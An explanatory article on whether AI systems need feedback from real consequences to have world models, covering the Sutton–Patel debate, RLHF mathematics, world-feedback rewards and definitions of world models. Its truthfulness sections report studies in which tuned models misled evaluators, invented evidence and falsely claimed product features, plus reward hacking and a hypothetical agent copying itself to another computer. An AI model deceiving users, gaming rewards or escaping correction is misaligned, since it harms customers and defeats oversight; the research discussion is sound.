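# World Feedback, Human Feedback and World Models: Whether AI Systems Must Learn from Consequences to Understand the World

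## The argument that language models lack contact with the world

The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned most of their abilities from text that people wrote. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about what such a system can know. Some argue that a learner finds out what the world is like only through the consequences of its mistakes, as when an animal misjudges a jump and falls, or a chess program misjudges a position and loses. On this view, a system trained on people's words, and then on their opinions of its answers, has missed those consequences, so it has a model of what people say but not of the world, and it does not understand its own output. Opponents reply that text contains a great deal of information about the world, and that a network could hardly predict text well without learning some of it. They add that developers now train language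 models on outcomes too.

### How a language model learns

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that did come next in the text more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. For example, a network predicts well after "The glass fell off the table and" if it gives a high probability to "broke", and it can learn to do so without a camera or a glass. The dispute is over whether a network trained this way has learned about things in the world, such as glass, or only about the sentences that mention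 them.

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, observes its situation, acts, and receives a reward, a number that records how well things went. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy, and training changes the policy so that actions that bring more reward become more likely. Nobody shows the agent the right action, so it has to try different ones, and what it tries affects what it sees next. In pretraining, by contrast, the text already contains the next token, and the network's guess doesn't change what comes next.

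Preference tuning comes after pretraining and uses methods from reinforcement learning. A pretrained network continues text, which is different from answering a question well. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train a second network to predict which answer people would choose. The second network's score then serves as the reward. This reward reflects what people judge good, usually before anyone knows what following the answer would lead to.

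### Five premises and two conclusions

Spelled out, the argument runs like this.

(1) A genuine world model predicts what will happen, including what follows from one's own actions.

(2) Agents whose success or survival depends on outcomes acquire such models.

(3) Learning from what people write or prefer does not supply them.

(4) Language models learn only from what people write or prefer.

First conclusion: language models lack genuine world models.

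(5) Understanding requires the contact with the world that learning from outcomes gives.

Second conclusion: language models do not understand.

The first conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4, with premise 1 defining "genuine". The inference does not need premise 2, because even if every agent that lives by outcomes acquires a world model, other systems might acquire one in some other way. Premise 2 instead provides a contrast case, which gives a reason to think that outcomes are what language models are missing and that more text would not help.

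The second conclusion depends on premises 4 and 5 but not on the first conclusion. A philosopher can accept that language models contain excellent world models and still deny that they understand anything, because those world models came from the wrong source. An engineer can think that language models predict the consequences of actions badly without taking a view on whether they understand anything. Premise 5 belongs to an older dispute over whether text alone can give words a meaning, and experiments on prediction will not settle it.

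Both conclusions need premise 4, which describes what companies do rather than a principle. That makes it the premise most likely to go out of date, and it is already wrong. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, in *RLBFF*, name RLHF and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as the two main kinds of reinforcement learning for language models. In the second kind, a rule or a program, such as a unit test for code or a proof checker, computes the reward. Neither conclusion follows as it stands for a model trained this way, and premise 2 even gives a reason to expect that training on outcomes will produce a world model.

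### Sutton's claim and Patel's replies

The best-known recent case for premises 1, 3 and 4 comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award. He made it in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*. Patel began with the common view that a network has to build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton disagreed with most of this. He said a world model would let a system predict what will happen, whereas language models can predict what a person would say. In his view, they mimic people who have world models without having one themselves.

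The contrast is less sharp than it sounds, because people write down what happens. A network that predicts the next line of a match report or a laboratory log predicts both what a person wrote and what happened. Sutton has a stronger case for the second half of premise 1, because pretraining text describes what followed from other people's actions and hardly ever what followed from the network's own.

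Patel objected that language models do make predictions, since a model asked how a user will respond will give an answer. Sutton accepted that it would answer but denied that this is a prediction in any substantive sense, because the model will not change if something else happens. Patel pointed out that a model working on a mathematics problem may notice that its approach is wrong and start again, and that next-token prediction is itself a guess followed by a correction. Sutton replied to the second point that the next token is an action, what the model should say, rather than the world's response.

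The argument conflates the complaint that language models do not predict consequences with the complaint that they do not learn from failed predictions once in use. The second complaint has no bearing on whether they have a world model, because a model can represent the world without being updated, as a printed map does.

Both complaints rest on a view about goals. Sutton follows the computer scientist John McCarthy, who defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Sutton argued that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no ground truth to check an answer against. Patel had suggested that imitation gives a model a good prior, a starting point from which it can learn by experience. Sutton rejected this too, because a prior is a first guess at the truth, and without a goal there is no truth to guess at. He also denied that next-token prediction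 is a goal, because predicting the tokens does not influence them. Patel then brought up the models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton conceded that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof, but said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions resembles planning, whereas an agent has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world.

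They also disagreed about how children learn. Patel thinks that much human learning is imitation. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on seal hunting in the Arctic, a skill with so many steps that nobody could reason it out alone, so the young have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted Henrich's account but gave it little weight, arguing that nobody gives an infant examples of how to move its eyes or hands. He sees imitation as a thin layer on top of the trial and error and prediction that people share with squirrels, and thinks that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel wanted to explain what lets people, unlike squirrels, make semiconductors. It is hard to see what experiment on a language model could settle this disagreement, since they want to explain different things.

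Sutton's account of an agent bears on premise 2. He divides an agent into four parts. Besides the policy, the agent has a value function, which estimates how well things are going. When a chess player captures a piece, the estimate rises, and the rise reinforces the move long before the game ends. The third part, a state representation, gives the agent its sense of where it is now. The fourth is the transition model, which holds the agent's beliefs about what its actions will do, and this is what Sutton means by a world model. Reward plays only a small part in teaching the transition model, because the agent learns it from everything it observes after acting. If he is right, success and failure by themselves teach an agent which actions work, and most of what it knows about the world comes from seeing what each action brings about.

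Patel returned to the subject in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (4 October 2025), first restating Sutton's case, in some respects more strongly than Sutton had. In this restatement, most of a language model's computing power is used to run it after release, when it learns nothing, and even reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards counts as learning from people, because people design the exercises and choose the skills. This is the best available defence of premise 4, but it stretches the premise considerably, because the person who writes a test does not decide whether the program passes.

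His weakest objection was that imitation is a form of reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, since the model's guess still has no effect on what comes next. His stronger, practical objection was that developers could not have trained a model from scratch, by reward alone, to solve Olympiad problems or write whole applications. The model needed a reasonable starting point from human data before it could succeed often enough to learn. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo started from human games and still became superhuman, although its successor AlphaZero, which started without them, was better.

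Patel also objected to how Sutton's side uses the term "world model". He wrote that denying the term to language models defines a world model by the process that supposedly builds one and ignores the capabilities that the concept implies. His own evidence that language models have those capabilities is thin. He uses them to learn about biology and history and finds them flexible and coherent, but Sutton could attribute that to the people whose explanations they imitate. Patel's point about definition is still a good one, because if "genuine" in premise 1 means "acquired by acting", premise 3 becomes true by definition and no experiment could count against it.

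### Sutton's position in 2026

In a June 2026 speech, Sutton instead distinguished AI systems by whether they come with a way to test what they produce. The Decoder covered the speech in *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*. Sutton described discovery as variation, evaluation and selective retention, and argued that ordinary generative AI produces variants but cannot tell which are good. He exempted systems that come with a test, calling them "capable of true creativity and true discovery". His examples include AlphaProof, a mathematics system, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a language model. So he does not apply his criticism to every system that uses a language model.

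In Shanghai on 19 July, Sutton returned to the word "model", as Hu Hanyan reported in *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿* (2026). He reserves it for the transition model and thinks it an abuse to call a mere neural network one. He also finds the currently fashionable view of world models as simulators of low-level physics far too narrow. He thinks a world model should answer questions such as "if I take this job, will I be happy?" Text is not obviously a bad source for answering that question, since people who wonder about it tend to ask somebody who has had the job.

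That same week he and his former student Khurram Javed announced a company, Oak Lab. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* quotes him on the company's belief that intelligence is "created and maintained from run-time experience". In a joint interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, the main complaint is that a language model's weights never change after release. Javed did not object to any amount of pretraining before release. Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning need not conflict in principle, but that people who favour one have tended to dismiss the other. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, and estimated that fluent language makes up a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

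Sutton said in the same interview that the field does not yet have a system that learns a model and then plans with it. He expected someone to find a counterexample, and Javed narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovered for itself. Even with the narrower claim, artificial agents that learn from outcomes do not yet, by Sutton's own account, have the kind of world model he wants, so premise 2 relies heavily on evidence from animals.

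Premise 4 survives only as a claim about quantity. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* describes the reward in language-model training as a single bit per attempt, which records either pass or fail or which of two answers was preferred. A model that works as an agent, for instance by running commands on a computer, also sees what each command returns, but Wolfe notes in *Agentic World Models* that standard training typically ignores this information. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) observe that such agents often struggle to anticipate the consequences of their actions. They therefore train the model to predict the next state and reward it when the prediction agrees with what the environment then shows. This comes close to Sutton's transition model, and they build it on top of a language model,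 in the order Patel had defended.

### Two uses of "reinforcement learning from world feedback"

David Silver and Sutton argued in a 2025 essay for learning from experience in place of human data. In 2026, two parties used the phrase "reinforcement learning from world feedback" for quite different things.

T. Bass self-published the concept note *Reinforcement Learning from World Feedback (RLWF)* on Zenodo on 23 March 2026. Bass uses the term for the lifelong process by which biological neural networks develop intelligence from physical, sensory, biochemical, emotional and social signals. Bass says this process begins at conception, which is odd because a fertilised egg has no neurons. In Bass's description, RLHF fine-tunes a frozen artificial architecture on approval, whereas an organism's architecture changes together with the feedback it receives. Bass infers a "grounding gap" between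 biological and artificial intelligence, which is close to premise 5. However, Bass also counts the approval of caregivers as world feedback, and a parent's smile expresses a human preference. Bass's objection to RLHF must therefore be that it lacks real consequences for a body that develops under them, not that its signal comes from people. This leaves open whether those consequences must include a threat to survival.

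The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) held a workshop in July under nearly the same name. The organisers' abstract, ICML's *RLxF*, defines world feedback as signals from physical, digital, economic or social systems that reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. Energy use, delays in a computer system, health indicators and market responses all qualify. The organisers give the practical reason that human judgements are expensive to scale up and capture such objectives poorly. On the workshop's own site (ICML, 2026), they propose to use world feedback "alongside or beyond" human feedback, and they list the technical problems, chiefly that real signals arrive late, noisy and incomplete. They mention "truly grounded intelligence", but nothing in their programme depends on what a machine understands. Because Bass's claim is about minds, the workshop's engineering programme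 could succeed completely without making premise 5 any more or less likely to be true.

One experiment in this engineering line shows that feedback from the world can make a system behave more safely without improving its world model. *Learning from World Feedback* describes a controller that simulates possible moves in a learned world model and chooses the best. Penalising moves whose predicted results are uncertain, a standard precaution, raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. The researchers replaced this penalty with signals more directly related to collisions: the distance to the nearest obstacle, the time left before impact, and a predictor trained on earlier collisions. The collision rate fell to between 1% and 14% without any change to the world model. The controller also planned about equally well with four different world models, although the worst had twice the prediction error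 of the best.

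## Human feedback and world feedback as training signals

The collision-avoidance controller learned from a distance sensor and a record of earlier crashes, whereas a chatbot's reward often comes from a person who has compared two answers. Much of the mathematics is the same, but the rewards are produced differently. Following one comparison through RLHF makes the difference easier to see.

### From a comparison to a reward

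RLHF usually has three stages. Developers first train the pretrained network on examples of good answers. They then train a separate network, the reward model, on people's comparisons of answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the first network so that the reward model scores its answers higher.

Suppose a customer asks a shopping assistant which of three televisions has 8K resolution, and none of them does. The starting model writes one answer that falsely says the cheapest set has 8K and another that says none of them does. A rater who cannot see the specifications prefers the false answer because it seems more helpful.

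The reward model gives each answer a score, r. To connect scores with choices, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(rater prefers "yes") = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(yes) − r(no))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training then minimises a loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

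loss = −log P(the answer that the rater chose)

Suppose the reward model initially scores "yes" at 0.4 and "no" at 0.9. It then gives the rater's choice, "yes", a probability of 0.38, and the loss is 0.97. Training pushes r(yes) up and r(no) down in proportion to the error, here 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. If the scores move to 0.8 and 0.5, the probability rises to 0.57 and the loss falls to 0.55.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Adding ten points to both would not change the loss, so no particular score means "true" or "good enough". The formula also includes no facts about the televisions, so the loss would be the same if the cheapest set did have 8K resolution.

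In the last stage, the policy π gives each answer y to a question x a probability, π(y|x). The starting model's probability is π₀(y|x). Developers adjust the policy to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

The second term penalizes the policy for drifting away from the starting model, and developers choose the strength of the penalty, β. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those the raters compared, so without the penalty, training tends to produce strange text that scores well. If the policy now gives "yes" a probability of 20% where the starting model gave it 5%, the natural logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.14, which reduces the score from 0.8 to 0.66.

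This objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β). If the starting model gave the two answers equally often, the false answer's 0.3-point lead in reward would make it about 20 times as likely as the true one with β at 0.1, but only 1.35 times as likely with β at 1. In the ideal case, preference tuning changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. Real training only approximates this. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy straight from the comparisons.

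Training on an outcome reward can use the same last stage, with a different number in place of r. For a program, the reward might be 1 if it passes every unit test and 0 otherwise. For a proof, a checker gives 1 if every step follows. A robot's reward can come from a sensor. A learned network can also produce an outcome reward. *Learning from World Feedback* compares its collision predictor to the reward models of RLHF. Both networks score a situation, but the reward models learned from raters' preferences and the collision predictor learned from whether the robot hit something.

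### Prejudgement and grounded reward

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, call verdicts like the one on the televisions "human prejudgement", because an expert judges what the agent did before it has had any consequences. They contrast this with grounded reward, which comes from the environment. A health assistant could earn reward from the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor from the student's exam results. Their main example of success is AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker.

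They argue that prejudgement usually puts a ceiling on an agent's performance, because the agent cannot discover a strategy its raters fail to appreciate. That is right, but people can often recognise a good answer they could not have produced, so the ceiling may be well above human performance.

They also argue from history. An agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to get beyond each way of thinking. This is a good argument that somebody has to run the experiments, but a poor one that everybody who understands the results has to run them, since most physicists learned quantum mechanics largely from lectures and books.

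For Silver and Sutton, a grounded reward can come from a person. A user's report that a cake was tasty counts as grounded because the user has eaten the cake. An expert who reads the recipe and expects a good cake is giving a prejudgement. Both are giving opinions, and both could use the same five-point scale, but only the eater's opinion depends on how the cake turned out.

"Likes" are harder to classify. Silver and Sutton list them as grounded signals, alongside profit and energy consumption. A reader likes a post after seeing it, so the like measures one effect of the post, which is that somebody enjoyed it. But if the post gives medical advice, readers usually like it before anyone has followed the advice. The like is then both world feedback about whether the post is popular and a prejudgement about whether the advice works. A thumbs-up at the end of a chat combines the two in the same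 way.

Exam results raise the same problem. They come after the teaching and depend on what the student learned, even though examiners wrote the questions and marked the answers. But if the student's goal is to hold a conversation in Madrid, the exam comes before that conversation, and the mark is the examiners' prediction of how it will go.

An outcome reward can also contain human error, in the choice of what to check. People write unit tests, even though they don't decide whether a program passes them. If whoever wrote a test was wrong about the correct output, the reward will be wrong every time.

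The materials simulator is the most doubtful example of world feedback on the list. Silver and Sutton would let an agent that searches for stronger materials earn reward from a simulator's figures for properties such as tensile strength, before anyone has tested the material itself. The simulator calculates these figures from equations, so they are forecasts, like the expert's opinion of the recipe. They can be much better forecasts, because engineers can check the simulator against real samples. They also don't depend on how persuasively the agent describes its material.

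In all these cases, the two kinds of signal differ in whether the judgement comes before or after the consequence, and a person can give either kind. The distinction therefore requires naming the consequence, since a like or an exam mark comes after one consequence and before another. This is a problem for premises 3 and 4, because they treat everything people write or prefer as one kind of source, although some of it, like the cake-eater's verdict, comes after the consequence.

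### Effects on truthfulness

A rater who judges an answer before its consequences are known must rely partly on how it sounds, so a policy can raise its reward by sounding right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs that the researchers could check against an average of 34 unit tests per problem.

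The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students with programming experience. They judged answers from before and after tuning, without knowing which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten.

| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after tuning | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after tuning |
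|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading; human judgements of this task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming; two simple unit tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved in any of the three settings. In the second setting, the evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% after tuning, which is worse than chance. The programmers spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so the evaluators had not stopped making an effort. After tuning, the reading model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote tangled code that could be wrong and still pass every test an evaluator thought of.

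Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings to train the programming model, so instead of human ratings they used a reward for any program that passed the two simplest unit tests for its problem. This reward matched the evaluators' verdicts almost as well as the evaluators matched each other (a correlation of 0.59 against 0.63). It was world feedback by the criterion of timing, because the program had already run, but the resulting programs still fooled people. When the researchers rewarded full correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. These results suggest that a reward that comes after the consequence protects against misleading answers only if it checks enough of the consequence.

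However, these results may not hold up. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They think these bugs may explain a large part of the findings. When they fixed the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Until somebody repeats the other experiments with corrected code, the percentages in the table are weak evidence about ordinary RLHF.

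*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tests timing more directly. In its main experiment, an assistant sees the prices and features of three products. The customer wants a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, but sees at most the prices. The customer's true utility is −1 for buying a product without that feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a product with the feature, it is the lowest price at which the feature was available divided by the price paid.

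A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the preferences for training. In the ordinary condition, it judged the conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight condition, it judged the conversation after deciding what to buy and finding out, in simulation, whether the product had the feature.

The mathematical difference is small. In both conditions, the rating represents the customer's expected utility over possible states of the world. An immediate rating is based on the customer's beliefs after talking to the assistant, so the assistant can raise it by making the customer more optimistic. A hindsight rating is based on outcomes that a separate model simulates without access to the conversation. The simulation may be inaccurate, but the assistant cannot raise its rating by misleading the customer about the product.

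Satisfaction rose during training with both kinds of rating, but true utility rose only with hindsight ratings and fell below zero with immediate ones. In a follow-up study, 200 people each used an assistant trained on either immediate ratings (RLHF) or hindsight ratings (RLHS). Right after the conversation, they rated the two assistants about equally, at 3.74 out of five for RLHF and 3.69 for RLHS. Once buyers had learned what they had bought, the average rating fell to 2.65 for RLHF but was 3.71 for RLHS. Average true utility was −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS, and 64% of buyers regretted their purchase with RLHF, compared with 23% with RLHS.

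These people only tested the finished assistants. During training, a language model gave all the feedback and every consequence was simulated, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work with real customers and purchases. It is still good evidence that the timing of feedback matters, because the same model's feedback produced a deceptive assistant in one condition and a much more honest one in the other.

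### Knowledge and reports

An assistant that starts telling customers falsehoods may no longer represent the truth internally, or it may still represent the truth but no longer report it. The distinction matters for the first conclusion, that language models lack genuine world models, because only the loss of the internal representation would be damage to a world model. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish the two cases. They took the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined it as speech produced without concern for whether it is true.

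Their method compares two answers from the same model. To estimate the model's internal belief, p, they ask it a multiple-choice question and take the probability it gives to the first token of the answer. The explicit claim, y, is 1 if the model tells the customer that a statement is true and 0 if it tells the customer that it is false. The Bullshit Index is then

BI = 1 − |correlation between p and y|

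Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it calls the first two true and the others false, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it calls the first and last true and the middle two false, the correlation is 0 and the index is 1, because its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. A consistent liar, who calls only the last two true, has a correlation of −0.99 and also an index of 0.01, because its claims still depend on what it believes. The index can't score a model that calls every statement true, as an over-eager salesman might, because the correlation is then undefined.

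Liang and colleagues applied the method to 3,600 shopping scenarios, using models they had tuned for immediate customer satisfaction. When Llama-3-8B's information showed that a product lacked the feature the customer wanted, the model claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before tuning and 67.9% after. When its information did not mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The association between the information and the claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.575 to 0.269.

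The model's multiple-choice answers did not get worse in the same way. The researchers conclude that the model had become uncommitted to reporting the truth more than confused about it.

This is probably right for their shopping assistant, but the evidence is narrower than the word "belief" suggests. The multiple-choice answer is another output of the model, and tuning on sales conversations may not have changed how the model answers in that format. If so, the experiment only compares two ways of asking. The facts about the products were also in the text the model had just been given, so the experiment tests whether the model still takes in that information and provides little evidence about what it learned in pretraining.

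Attempts to detect misleading answers from a network's internal activity have had mixed results. Earlier researchers used a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from that activity, to detect flawed programs from a model they had deliberately trained to write them. It worked almost perfectly. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on models that had become misleading through tuning, and it did little better than chance. Those models may have contained no internal sign that an answer was wrong, or the probe may have been designed to detect a different sign.

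Other evidence suggests that tuning mostly affects what a model says, rather than what it knows. The ideal solution of the RLHF formula only reweights what the starting model would say. In the *RLHS* study, tuning on immediate ratings lowered Llama-3-8B's average score on a set of hallucination tests only from 0.44 to 0.43, although the same kind of training had made shopping assistants much less honest. Tuning on hindsight ratings raised the score to 0.50. Heavier tuning might still damage knowledge, but these results make a false statement from a tuned model poor evidence that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

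Human preferences may even improve a world model. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy work with transition models, which make errors where training data are sparse. They propose showing people sequences of events that such a model generates and asking which look more plausible. Training then uses the Bradley–Terry formula to make the preferred sequences more probable. People can judge plausibility because they easily notice when objects move in impossible ways. This is human feedback in the strict sense, because the events have not happened when people judge them, but it conveys some of what people know about how the world behaves. Premise 3 is therefore too strong if it means that preferences can never contribute to a world model.

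### Problems with world feedback

World feedback is often sparse. A single pass-or-fail verdict is of least help on the tasks a model most needs to learn. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* includes a calculation that makes this concrete. In a common method, the model makes N attempts at a task, and training compares each reward with the average of the group. If all the attempts fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. With a probability p of success on each attempt, the chance of this is

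p^N + (1 − p)^N

If a model solves a task once in a hundred attempts, it learns nothing from 92% of groups of eight attempts, compared with under 1% if it solves the task half the time. This supports Patel's point that a model needs a reasonable starting point before it can learn from reward. More detailed feedback also helps, such as an error message that identifies which line of a program failed.

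Even a precise measurement can arrive too late or depend on too many other things to be a useful reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trying to reduce global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels as its reward. The whole world economy affects those levels, so one agent's contribution would be almost impossible to detect. The agent would have to learn mostly from more immediate signals that somebody had chosen because they seemed likely to matter, so its training would again depend on human prejudgement.

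The more serious problem is reward hacking, in which an agent raises its reward without doing what the reward was for. Wen and colleagues list older cases. A boat in a racing game circled and hit the same target repeatedly because hitting targets earned points, and a summarising model learned to score well on ROUGE, an automatic measure, while producing barely readable summaries. The programs that passed two easy tests and failed others would also count. Reward hacking happens with human feedback too, when a model exploits the raters' mistakes. Flattery doesn't affect the result of a unit test, but the test may still leave out most of what the programmer wanted.

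Steven Byrnes, who works on how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, makes this his main objection to Silver and Sutton. He thinks grounded signals do not specify what people want, and that a capable enough agent would maximise them in ways nobody would accept. For example, an agent whose reward is the user's fitness data has a reason to force the user to exercise. Adding a penalty for signs of distress would give it a reason to suppress those signs. Byrnes grants that patching the reward each time something goes wrong works for today's systems, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the patch and plan around it.

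Silver and Sutton anticipated part of this worry. They propose a reward function that is itself a neural network, which selects and combines signals to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep duration and steps taken. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the combination. The agent pursues the measured signals, while the system as a whole pursues the user's satisfaction. They think signs of human concern could correct a bad reward before an agent told to make paperclips had used up the Earth's resources, though they say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

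Byrnes replies that choosing flexibly among reward functions does not help if every one of them would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. He supports this premise with examples but has no proof that it holds for every possible combination of signals, and he expects that a safe reward function exists somewhere. His narrower point, that some consequences are irreversible the first time they happen, is much harder to dispute. If an agent copied itself to another computer, for example, feedback afterward would come too late to correct it.

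The proposal also uses a human's report as the final standard. If users report their satisfaction after living with the results, this is world feedback, as in the cake-eating example. If they report it earlier, the agent has an incentive to make them optimistic, as the shopping assistant does. Either way, Byrnes's objection concerns an agent's goals, not its knowledge. An agent that manipulates its user's fitness data would have to predict the effects of its actions fairly well, so reward hacking gives no reason to doubt that outcomes can teach a system about the world.

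## What counts as a world model

Under Premise 1, a genuine world model predicts what will happen, including what follows from one's own actions. Other writers use the term more loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) reports that it is applied to learned simulators, video generators and predictors of a system's dynamics, and adds that even a policy can count as containing a world model implicitly. Two people who disagree about whether language models have a world model may therefore have different properties in mind.

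### Four definitions in one small house

A house has a kitchen, a hall and a bedroom in a row, with a door between each room and the next. A robot vacuum cleaner can move left, towards the kitchen, or right, towards the bedroom.

A state representation is information inside the system about the current situation, but not about what happens next. Here it covers which of three rooms the robot is in and whether each of two doors is open, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible states, such as (hall, kitchen door open, bedroom door shut).

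Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, use "world model" in this sense and leave the effects of actions to later work. They require a simple function, such as a linear probe, that recovers the state from the network's internal activity. Let w be the full condition of the house, α(w) what the robot's camera records, f the network's processing up to some layer, g the probe, and φ(w) the simplified state. The requirement is

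g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

For the robot, φ ignores the wallpaper and keeps the room and the two doors. Li and colleagues also require that an equally simple probe must be unable to find the same facts in the network's input or output, because otherwise the requirement would be too easy to meet. For example, if the owner radios the name of the room to the robot, finding that name inside the network shows only that the network kept it.

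A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state:

P(next state | state, action)

For the house, it needs 24 entries, one for each combination of the 12 states and two actions. Suppose nobody moves the doors and the robot's wheels slip one time in ten. If the robot is in the hall and both doors are open, "right" takes it to the bedroom with probability 0.9 and leaves it in the hall with probability 0.1. If the bedroom door is shut, "right" leaves it in the hall with probability 1. Premise 1 describes this kind of model.

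A causal model also gives the results of interventions, including ones that are not among the system's own actions. Suppose the owner is at home half the time. On arriving, she always switches on a lamp in the hall and opens the bedroom door, and on leaving she switches off the lamp and shuts the door. In every record of the house, the lamp and the door agree perfectly. Now suppose a timer switches the lamp on at a random moment, which statisticians write as do(lamp on):

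P(bedroom door open | lamp on) = 1

P(bedroom door open | do(lamp on)) = 0.5

A predictor fitted only to the records gives the correct first probability but can't be used to work out the second. A causal model gives both correctly because it specifies that the owner's comings and goings affect the lamp and the door, and that the lamp does not affect the door. A transition model could also handle this case if "switch on the lamp" were one of its actions, but it covers only the actions on its list.

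The fourth definition concerns behaviour: a system has a world model if it extends what it has learned to new cases in ways that match the structure of the world. If the robot finds the bedroom door shut from the hall side, it should expect to find it shut from the bedroom side too. It should also make the same predictions in the hall whether it came from the kitchen or the bedroom. A system can be highly accurate without meeting this definition. Quanta Magazine describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having learned a coherent map of the streets. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random, its performance fell sharply.

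### Whether the system uses its model

A system can have a model that makes no difference to what it does. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, avoided this problem by design. They first trained a large network to model an agent's environment and then trained a small controller to act using that network. In a single network trained all at once, the model is not guaranteed to affect the system's actions. The vacuum cleaner's network might contain an accurate floor plan while its motors respond only to the bumper. A probe would find the plan, but erasing it would not change the robot's route.

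Researchers test whether a network uses a representation by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes to match. Li and colleagues describe a network that earlier researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether a review was favourable. When the earlier researchers fixed that neuron at zero, the network wrote unfavourable text, and when they fixed it at one, the text was favourable. Li and colleagues call a model that passes this test "causal", meaning that it affects the output, not that it models what causes customers to be happy.

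### Five test cases

| Case | State representation | Transition model | Causal model | Generalises as the world's structure dictates | System acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table of all past outcomes | No | For recorded cases | No | No | No |
| Orrery | Yes | Without actions | No | No | No |
| Weather simulator that never acts | Yes | Without actions of its own | Yes, where its physics is right | Yes, where its physics is right | No |
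| Thermostat | One fact | No | No | No | Yes |
| Person who knows a city only from books | Layout, but not today's conditions | Yes, roughly | Yes, roughly | Yes, roughly | Yes, when planning a trip |

The lookup table can qualify as a world model because the definition does not exclude memorisation. In a house with 24 combinations of state and action, a long enough record of past outcomes is the transition model, with frequencies in place of probabilities. In a larger world, most situations are new, and the table has no entry for them. Li and colleagues deliberately exclude lookup tables. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up the sequence of moves, but they see no point in calling that a model of the game.

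Philosophers call a conversational version of this case Blockhead, after Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that retrieves a prewritten reply to anything a questioner might say. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) reports a consensus that Blockhead would not be intelligent, and treats the suspicion that language models are Blockheads as the hypothesis that evidence has to refute.

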